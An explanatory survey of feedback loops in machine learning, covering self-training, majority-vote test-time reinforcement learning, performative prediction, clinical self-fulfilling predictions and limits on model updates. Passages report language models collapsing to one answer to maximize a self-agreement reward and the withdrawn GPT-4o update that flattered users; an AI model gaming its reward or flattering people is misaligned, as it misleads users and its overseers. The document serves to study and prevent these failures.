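When a small change to the training data strengthened its correlation with color, the classifier relied more on color, and self-training lowered its accuracy by five points instead of raising it by nine. On photographs of faces, where hair color matched gender perfectly in the labelled data but not in the new data, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In that experiment, the network also kept training on the original labelled pictures, which may have helped keep it stable.

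The Waterbirds network started at 83% average accuracy but only 65% on its weakest group, and its accuracy on that group then fell further, so starting at 82% is not necessarily safe. The theorem depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the shortcut, which average accuracy measures only indirectly.

The theorem's guarantee also assumes that the shortcut has no predictive value in the new data, so it does not cover shortcuts that remain somewhat predictive after deployment, as real ones often do. For example, whether Google has indexed a web address still helps predict whether the address is used for phishing.

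### Language models that reward agreement

*TTRL* (2025) applies the same idea to language models through test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on questions without an answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer serves as the label. The model then trains on 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for each one whose answer matches the label and 0 for the rest.

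Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 64 samples is right about 93% of the time, but this falls to about 4% if the model is right only 40% of the time. Voting is more likely to help on most mathematical questions because they have many possible wrong answers, and a right answer with a 30% share wins the vote if no wrong answer reaches 30%.

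*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with repeated training under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a family of methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency. All of them sharpen the model's initial preferences.

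Sharpening can improve accuracy substantially. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tested 42 combinations of seven models and several benchmarks, and found that majority-vote training raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average. Their method, which also weighs how similar the solutions' reasoning is, raised it by 21.7 points. The small difference suggests that the plain vote already achieves most of the available improvement, though their method reached the plain vote's final accuracy in 54–70% fewer steps.

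The gains depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B gained 21 and 28 points on two sets of problems that suited it, but only 0.3 points on a third, where it started at 1.5%. A Llama model that started at 0.8% on the third set gained nothing.

### From early gains to one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems that weren't in those collections. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the collections, it matched training with the correct answers.

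On the third collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Over the same period, accuracy kept rising slowly when the model was trained with correct answers. Just as the self-rewarded model's accuracy fell, its reward for agreeing with itself jumped, and its outputs abruptly diverged from the original model's. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other collections when training went beyond two passes.

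A collapsed model, which gives the same answer to every problem, earns the maximum reward because all its samples agree. Shafayat and colleagues argue that long training should be expected to produce this collapse, particularly when collapsing is easier than learning to solve the problems.

Shared parameters help spread one answer across questions, much as the shift b spread "cat" across pictures. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small language model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and was rewarded for agreeing with itself. It came to choose the same letter for most questions. The experiments also included an exploration bonus, which rewarded the model for trying less likely answers. In some settings, a bonus large enough to keep a model with varied answers from collapsing was too small to restore variety to one that had already collapsed.

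Collapse can also be hard to notice from the text. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that kept writing mostly orderly reasoning but put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box. Their scores on programming and general-knowledge tests stayed about the same, so tests of other abilities would not have revealed the problem.

Every self-reward method that He and colleagues tried showed the same rise and fall. The methods collapsed at different times, depending mainly on the starting model and much less on engineering choices. Kongsilp's small models also improved and then declined when they judged their own work.

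Training on small datasets, however, avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong, so He and colleagues recommend the method for adapting to a small, specialized set of questions. Popular benchmarks are small, which may help reconcile the large average gains with the failures. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, compared with 17,398 in DAPO.

### Rising averages and failing questions

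Even without a general collapse, a model can get worse on some questions while its average accuracy rises. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Another 44.5% were solvable from the start and stayed solvable.

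The balance varied greatly between models. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The Llama model's average rose by eight points even though it got worse on more than half of the problems, so its gains on the rest must have been larger. Lin and colleagues call the headline gains "largely an illusion of learning," which is fair if learning means solving new kinds of problems. But a user who asks a question once benefits when a model reliably gives an answer it used to find only some of the time. Qwen3-4B improved by 36 points and got worse on almost no problems.

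The damage happens early in training. Among problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer started winning the vote, the model rarely recovered, because correct solutions no longer earned a reward.

Chance can decide which answer a model learns to favor. When two answers are almost equally common, a vote among 64 samples is close to a coin toss, but training rewards the winner as if it were correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reliability as varying from question to question and depending on the finite number of samples. A high update rate makes the problem of accidental winners worse, because one accidental majority can shift the odds of the next vote before further samples can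 correct it.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign of falling test accuracy that needs no labels. Early in training, the majority answer to many problems keeps changing from step to step, and these changes become less frequent before accuracy visibly falls. The sign is ambiguous by itself, because the majority answer also stabilizes when the model converges on the right answer.

An outside check removes the ambiguity. He et al. report preliminary evidence that models keep improving during training, without collapse, when the reward comes from tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Shafayat et al. recommend the simpler safeguard of testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers, so that developers can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

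## Models retrained on responses they have influenced

Labels from outside a model can correct its mistakes, but only if its predictions haven't influenced them. When a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on the defaults. Unlike the self-training models, which learned from their own answers with no person involved, the bank's model learns from real events, but its predictions helped cause some of them.

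In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. Traffic forecasts change the routes drivers take, and recommendations change what people like. Each retrained model therefore changes the data used for the next retraining, and the process may or may not converge.

### When retraining settles

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data that appear once people are using the model. Each retraining collects data from D(θₜ) and chooses the θₜ₊₁ with the lowest average loss on them. Whether this converges depends on three quantities:

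- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
- β is the smoothness of the loss. Its gradient changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point move by 1.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction, which the earlier bound on drift called μ.

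If two versions of the model are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most βε. Since the loss curves by at least γ, that change moves the best parameters by at most βε/γ. If ε < γ/β, this is less than 1, so every retraining brings the two versions closer together, and the model converges to a single stable point, where further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge when ε ≥ γ/β, though it may still do so.

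For example, buyers and sellers might use a website's estimates of house prices as a guide. At an estimate of $300,000, houses of a certain type sell for $300,000 on average, and each extra dollar on the estimate changes the average price by s dollars. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. Here ε is the absolute value of s. Each retraining sets the estimate to the latest average price, which multiplies the estimate's distance from $300,000 by s. The table starts from an estimate of $310,000.

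| s | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $305,000 | $302,500 | $301,250 | $300,010 |
| 1.2 | $312,000 | $314,400 | $317,280 | $361,917 |
| −1.2 | $288,000 | $314,400 | $282,720 | $361,917 |

In the second row, the model's errors change the responses in ways that make those errors look correct. In the third, the loop overshoots, perhaps because a high estimate leads so many owners to list their houses that prices fall.

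A lower update rate fixes only the overshooting. If the website moves its estimate a fraction η of the way to the latest average price, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1−s). With s = −1.2 and η = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.1 and the estimate settles quickly. With s = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, so the error grows at any positive update rate. At η = 0.1, it grows by 2% per update instead of 20%.

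Even a stable point may not have the lowest error. In another example based on one from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts 75%, and 75% default. If a model predicts 83% instead, about 77% default. Its squared error is slightly lower, despite the gap between prediction and outcome, because individual defaults are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%. Training that accounts for the model's influence but rewards only accuracy can therefore favor a model that causes more defaults.

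### Noise and bias inside the loop

Below the threshold, a loop can still magnify errors. Suppose each average price in the example also contains independent noise of variance σ². The estimate's long-run variance is then

V = ησ²/((1−s)(2 − η(1−s)))

When s = 0, this is the variance of Deming's funnel. If the feedback is instead biased, so that every recorded price is too high by b, the estimate settles too high by b/(1−s), whatever the update rate.

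| η | s | Noise variance, if σ² = 1 | Final shift, if b = 1 | Updates to reach half the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.053 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 10 | 693 |

At s = 0.9, the loop makes both kinds of error about ten times larger, because an accidental overestimate raises later prices, which then seem to confirm it. Cutting η to a tenth removes nine-tenths of the noise variance. The final shift stays the same size but takes ten times as long to arrive. The delay helps if someone uses it to look for the bias, but real changes in house prices also take ten times as long to reach the estimate.

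### What older data add

A developer can retrain on data collected under several earlier versions of the model instead of taking only a partial step at each update. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging the last two snapshots of the data extends the range of cases in which retraining is guaranteed to converge. In the paper's framework, which measures changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.155. The stable points are the same as with ordinary retraining, so using older data doesn't lead to a better final model.

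In a simulation of credit scoring, applicants the model rejected changed some of their details. Using two snapshots instead of one nearly halved the shift in the model's loss after each deployment, particularly early on. Longer windows helped further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The memory and time needed grew in proportion to the length of the window.

The house price example suggests that averaging two snapshots helps most when successive errors point in opposite directions. With s = −1.2, successive overshoots partly cancel, so the averaged estimate converges. Averaging helps less with s = 1.2, where the errors all point the same way and their growth only slows from 20% to about 13% per retraining. Old snapshots also go out of date if prices change for reasons unrelated to the website.

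### A theory of AI and shared beliefs

Language models learn from text written by people, which increasingly reflects what those people learned from language models. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze this loop mathematically, without data from real models or their users.

In their model, each person starts with one noisy but unbiased observation of a fixed truth. No further evidence arrives. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to, and also give some weight to an AI aggregator, whose output a follows the rule

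a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1−ρ)m(t)

Here m(t) is an average of people's current beliefs, weighted by the training weights. The update rate is 1 − ρ, so a low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the best available estimate, which is the unweighted average of all the original observations.

In the main theorem, the majority group is π times as large as the minority group, and links within a group are h times as likely as links between groups. A developer rarely knows h or how heavily each group relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that shrink the learning gap for all levels of reliance strictly between 0 and 1 and for every h in a range that starts above 2π and ends above 20π.

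They prove that when ρ is above a threshold, a range of weights always helps. Below the threshold, such weights have measure zero, so a weight chosen at random has no chance of being one of them, although isolated values may exist.

Their formula for the consensus shows what goes wrong. When π = 2 and h = 50, the majority contains 67% of the people but, without an aggregator, has 80% of the influence on the consensus. The table shows the majority's influence when the aggregator gives each group a training weight equal to its share of the population.

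| Weight that people give the aggregator | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both groups | 71% | 67% |
| 1% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 96% | 74% |

In the first row, even the fast aggregator helps. In the second row, the minority relies mostly on an aggregator that mostly reflects the majority, and with fast updating the minority's own observations have almost no influence.

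The slow aggregator does well because it retains information from its first output, which averages people's beliefs before they influence one another. If ρ approaches 1 while reliance stays fixed, the consensus approaches that first output. This retention is also the main reason for caution in applying the theorem. The truth in this model never changes and no new evidence arrives, so keeping old information does no harm. If the truth drifted, the slow aggregator would spread outdated beliefs, and the theorem gives no rate that balances this risk against the risk of learning from beliefs the aggregator has already influenced.

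Slow updating doesn't correct badly chosen training weights either. If a very slow aggregator gives the majority a weight of 90%, everyone reaches a consensus in which the majority has 90% of the influence, which is worse than having no aggregator. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when both groups rely on the aggregator equally, a majority weight above π²/(π²+1), or 80% in this example, always widens the learning gap. Favoring the minority can help at moderate levels of segregation but do harm at low and high ones.

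In the theory, giving each topic its own aggregator improves learning on every topic if each aggregator learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Replacing these aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

### When a doctor's trust turns an error into a label

In a hospital, a wrong prediction can cause the event that seems to confirm it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. A doctor who trusts the model switches the patient from treatment to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital's records show a correct prediction.

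They simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. At the start, the model wrongly predicted death for about 20% of survivors.

At full trust, about 18 of every 100 new patients would then receive a false death label, compared with 10 real deaths. Nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths would be the model's errors. Adam and colleagues present the simulation as a worst case. A real hospital would probably notice if its death rate almost tripled. At 50% trust, the false labels fall to 9 per 100 patients, which is close to half of all recorded deaths.

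Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and then frozen, but with the loop it did worse. The false positive rate rose with each update under full trust, and more slowly under partial trust. In one test, the model predicted death for more and more patients who survived. Its AUC, a standard measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed level throughout because the order of the patients barely changed.

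The false positive rate depended heavily on how much old data the model kept. It rose fastest when each update took one gradient step on the newest batch alone. Retraining on only the past year of data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapted quickly after the hospital changed its record system. Keeping less old data helps a model adapt to real drift, but it also lets false labels dominate the training data sooner.

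*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, tested the frequency of updates separately. The researchers updated models after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records, with the same total amount of data and assuming full trust. When the models kept all earlier data, frequency made no significant difference. When they kept only the latest 5,000 records, frequent updates did significantly more damage. Without the loop, frequency made no difference with either method. But the researchers had shuffled the hospital records for this test, which removed any drift, so the test could not show the benefits of frequent updates.

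The same study gives good evidence that biased errors do more harm than noisy ones. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, but a random half of its errors never became labels. Another had a rate of 10%, and all of its errors became labels. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. A likely reason is that random corrections leave some similar patients with the right label, while in the second model every survivor with a high enough score is mislabelled.

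Biased errors are also harder to find. The researchers tried three methods of detecting false labels in income and credit-risk data. On the income data, all three found random errors more often than chance would, but the errors caused by the model were harder to detect. On the credit data, none found the model's errors more often than chance would.

Keeping old data only dilutes such errors. If 18% of new labels are false and there is twice as much new data as original data, 12% of all labels are false, and the share rises towards 18% as more new data arrive. Keeping false labels out of the training data works better. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to run the next update without any of the patients the model had flagged. Adam and colleagues also suggest recording doctors' opinions of a random sample of patients before and after they see the prediction, to measure how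 much the model changes those opinions.

### When a correct alert removes its own evidence

A useful model can also corrupt the data it is retrained on. If it correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors intervene in time, the patient's record has the warning signs but no bad outcome. A model retrained on many such records learns to treat those signs as harmless.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this kind of retraining with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who correctly triggered no alert fell from 44% to 27%, a relative loss of 39%. That is the top of the 9% to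 39% range that HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports from the published version.

The drop is surprisingly large given how few deaths were prevented. Part of it may be because the simulation also gave bad outcomes to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly scored as low-risk, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of a low score. Performance mostly levelled off after one or two retrainings.

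Evidence from a deployed system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. The setting closest to the real system assumed that 10% of alerts changed the outcome. In that setting, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

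Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. However, this leaves only the flagged patients who deteriorated, so a model trained on the remaining data could overestimate the danger.

Retraining less often would delay this loop as well, but the false labels all wrongly indicate safety, so collecting more of them doesn't cancel the error. Replacing a model can be riskier than leaving it in place. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that a new risk score becomes miscalibrated if the old score prompted interventions while the data were being collected. In Scotland, family doctors already see a score for the risk of emergency admission and may act on it, so a new score could rate some patients as safe only because the old one had prompted their doctors to help them. *Development and assessment of a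 machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a practical problem in introducing a new version.

Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while remaining accurate, and that a drop in accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping them.

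### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user feedback making a language model worse, although nearly all of the documentation comes from OpenAI. The company trains updates like this one by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights determine what the model learns.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its second account, the update included the reward signal based on users' ratings and changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also saw cases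 where a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

A small change in reward weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.04 higher overall. At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher. The weights determine which answer the model moves towards, and the learning rate affects how soon it changes.

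Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely but would not have shown whether the answers were good for people. The experts' judgment was a separate source of evidence, so it was more informative than its small sample suggests.

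OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Frequent retraining is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The size of the change may have mattered, since training for less time on the new rewards might have produced a milder shift. But OpenAI has not published the reward weights, the learning rate or separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Its explanation points mainly to a biased signal that had gained too much weight, which smaller steps would not have corrected.

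Most of the changes that OpenAI announced address the signal and the tests. It said it would:

- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behavior such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first
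- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but the model can influence it too. People may grow used to flattery, or those who dislike it may leave and stop giving ratings. Unlike either measure, the tests for sycophancy don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

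## Rules that limit each update

Most of OpenAI's remedies changed the feedback or the tests. Engineers can also limit each update so that an extreme observation or a long run of biased ones changes the model less, though every such limit also blocks some useful learning.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient g that is longer than a threshold τ and leaves its direction unchanged:

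clipped g = g × min(1, τ/‖g‖)

Clipping gradients to a maximum norm τ limits each update of plain gradient descent to a distance of at most ητ, where η is the learning rate. Clipping helps most when noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are so common that the variance may be infinite. It keeps the noise term in the error bound of stochastic gradient descent finite. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) explains that without clipping, this term can be infinite, so the method may fail to converge.

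Lowering the clipping threshold reduces variance but increases bias. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) works out this trade-off for several kinds of noise. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) proves that when the noise is lopsided, a model with a fixed threshold can settle permanently at the wrong point.

Suppose a shop keeps a running estimate of its delivery time. Nine parcels in ten take 3 days and the tenth takes 13, so the average is 4 days. If the shop clips every error at 2 days, the estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance:

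0.1 × 2 = 0.9 × (estimate − 3)

This gives an estimate of 3.2 days, and data from more parcels will not correct the bias. At η = 0.01, clipping cuts the variance of the estimate from 0.045 to 0.0025, but the bias raises the mean squared error to 0.61. At η = 0.5, the noise matters more than the bias, and clipping lowers the mean squared error from 3.0 to about 0.8. In this example, clipping reduces the mean squared error only when η is above about 0.13.

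Clipping can also slow early training. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) compared clipped and plain gradient descent under noise of varying severity. Clipping reduced the variance every time, and at a middle level of severity it gave a smaller error after about 400 steps. Under the heaviest noise, plain gradient descent did much better in some cases because the clipped version began with very small steps. The experiment used clipping thresholds from theory without tuning them, which may explain the slow start.

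### Limits on how far the outputs move

Two parameter changes of the same length can have very different effects on what a model does. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning therefore often limit the change in the model's output probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities p and the old ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

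It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate.

A trust region is a hard limit on how far an update can move a model from its previous version. Training estimates the benefit of an update from responses the old model wrote, and these become a poorer guide as the new model moves away from it. *TROLL* (2025) applies the limit to each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If an update moves a token's probabilities too far from the previous model's, the method replaces them with the closest probabilities inside the limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the improvement from an update, which support using trust regions for language models.

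Small changes to individual tokens can add up over a long response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens, which influence everything after them, and also limits the total change accumulated up to each point in the response.

A trust region can also be too tight. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes an early rule, later replaced, that accepted a response only if the new model's probabilities for its tokens were, on average, between 0.999 and 1.001 times the old model's. This rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

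A KL penalty is a softer limit. The model maximizes

average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

where the reference is usually a copy of the model from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors.

If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model, the probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer gets 0.04 more reward than an honest one, and the reference model flatters 10% of the time. The trained model then flatters 14% of the time at β = 0.1, 86% at β = 0.01, and always with no penalty. Longer training doesn't raise these figures if the reference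 model stays fixed.

The KL penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate as training continues, which shrinks the updates. It addresses this by replacing the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference at regular intervals, to allow progress without a single large shift.

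*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets worked better in experiments than either a fixed penalty or dividing β by 2, 3, 4 and so on at successive stages. Resetting and dividing β nevertheless have the same optimum if every stage runs to completion. In the flattery example, ten completed stages at β = 0.1, with a reset after each, therefore lead to the same 86% as a single stage at β = 0.01. Resetting the reference limits the change in each stage, but the total change can keep growing as stages are added.

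### Many small steps in one direction

The same problem affects any limit on individual steps. If no step can be longer than c, biased feedback that always pushes a parameter the same way can still move it as far as n × c in n steps.

A pull towards the starting point limits the total. Let θ₀ be the parameter's starting value and λ the strength of the pull:

new θ = θ + step − λ(θ − θ₀)

The pull grows with distance. At a distance of c/λ, it cancels the largest allowed step, so the parameter can't move any farther. The table shows the maximum movement with c = 0.001 and λ = 0.001.

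| Steps | Limit on step length only | With the pull as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |

Noise is much less dangerous here than bias. If each step were 0.001 in a random direction, the parameter would typically end up only about 0.3 from where it started after 100,000 steps, even without the pull.

The pull also limits real learning. If the right value is now 5 away from the starting point, the parameter in the table can never reach it. Even without a limit on step length, a running estimate with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 moves only 91% of the way from its starting value to the true one. The estimate also absorbs 91% of any bias in the feedback, because the pull reduces the effect of true and false signals by the same proportion.

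Pulling parameters toward a fixed value does the least harm in directions that the data don't determine, such as the difference between the weights of two words that always appear together, because the data contain no information there for the pull to suppress. The variance of such a parameter would otherwise keep growing, but with the pull it levels off at about η²σ²/(2λ).

AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, applies a similar pull through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter towards zero. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that AdamW can converge only to points that meet the conditions for minimizing the loss while keeping every parameter within a fixed distance of zero. Because this limit is centered on zero, it doesn't keep a deployed model close to the parameters its developers tested.

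### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Control engineers faced these problems decades ago. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain that an adaptive controller adds up its errors over time, so a persistent disturbance can make a parameter grow without limit. Engineers can prevent this by giving the controller commands that vary enough, relative to the disturbance, to keep its estimates accurate, or by changing the update rule in one of several ways.

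| Rule | What happens at each update | What the engineer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | The parameter changes only if the error is larger than d | d, usually from the largest expected disturbance |
| Leakage | A pull of strength λ towards a fixed value accompanies the usual change | The strength and the fixed value, often zero |
| Projection | The parameter changes as usual but stops at the edge of an allowed range | A range that contains the right value |

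*Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) compares dead zones and projection on a system with one unknown parameter. The controller must hold an output x at zero. In the simplest version of the system, the controller's estimate of the parameter rises at a rate proportional to x², so it can never fall. Under a constant disturbance, the estimate can rise without limit even while x approaches zero.

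A dead zone stops the estimate from changing while the output x is within D/a of its target, zero, where D is the largest disturbance the engineer expects and a is the controller's fixed gain. With a = 1 and D = 0.1, the output is certain to end up within 0.1 of the target if no disturbance exceeds 0.1. If a cautious engineer sets D to 1 instead, the output is only certain to end up within 1 of the target, even if the disturbance disappears.

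Projection lets the output return to exactly zero when there is no disturbance, but even the smallest disturbance can prevent this. Projection acts only when the estimate reaches the edge of its allowed range, so a range that is too wide gives little protection.

Sanei and French compared the dead zone and projection by their worst cases, adding the largest output, the largest control signal and the fastest change in that signal. The dead zone does better if projection's allowed range is wide enough. If the assumed disturbance is large enough and the parameter is uncertain enough, projection does better. Either method can be worse than the other by any factor, so the choice depends on whether the engineer knows more about the disturbance or about the parameter.

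Projection suits the heating controller described earlier, which became unstable once its estimate of the heater's strength fell below half the true value. Suppose the engineer knows that the strength is between 0.15 and 0.25 and keeps the estimate in that range. The worst case for overshooting is an estimate of 0.15 when the true value is 0.25. The estimate is then 60% of the true value, which is still above half, so any overshooting dies out.

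In *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023) tested dead zones on a quadcopter. Their autopilot adjusts its own gains in flight. In earlier work, some gains kept changing after the drone was already flying acceptably, and the autopilot eventually failed.

One study compared a fixed autopilot, an adaptive one without a dead zone, and three adaptive ones with different dead zones on the same winding path, first in simulation and then with a real drone. All four adaptive autopilots followed the path better than the fixed one. But without a dead zone, the gains drifted and the drone's pitch oscillated rapidly between about 20 and 50 seconds into the flight. All three dead zones suppressed the oscillations with little effect on how well the drone followed the path.

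The simplest of the three dead zones, which ignored small errors and used larger ones in full, gave the least drift and the most stable flight. The other two phased the correction in smoothly. The tests covered one path and one type of drone, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. The four adaptive autopilots differed much more in pitch error than in position, which shows that position measurements can look good while the gains are drifting.

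Dead zones ignore small errors, so they suit small, persistent disturbances such as sensor noise. They are less useful for a recommender, where a skipped track produces a large error whether or not the skip reflects the listener's taste. Clipping instead uses small errors in full and limits large ones.

Leakage, which engineers call σ-modification, needs no estimate of the disturbance. But *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage alone can cause bursts, the kind of sudden misbehavior that engineers want to prevent.

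Leakage can start a burst while a system is quiet. Suppose an unstable system needs an adaptive gain of at least 1, the gain is now 2, and leakage pulls it towards zero by 1% per second. The errors are too small to push the gain back up, so the gain falls below 1 after about 69 seconds. The output then grows exponentially until the errors are large enough to restore the gain. Pulling the gain towards 2 instead of zero would prevent this burst, but choosing that target requires knowing that a gain of 2 is safe.

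### Checking each gradient against earlier ones

Other rules use the pattern of recent feedback to decide whether to apply an update at all. *CAdam* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Adam optimizer in this way for recommenders that learn continuously from clicks.

CAdam first adds the new gradient g to m, Adam's running average of past gradients, and then changes a parameter only if

m × g > 0

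which means that the two have the same sign. A mistaken click often produces a gradient that opposes the average, so CAdam skips it. After a real change in users' behavior, the new gradients go on opposing the average until it reverses, and the updates then resume.

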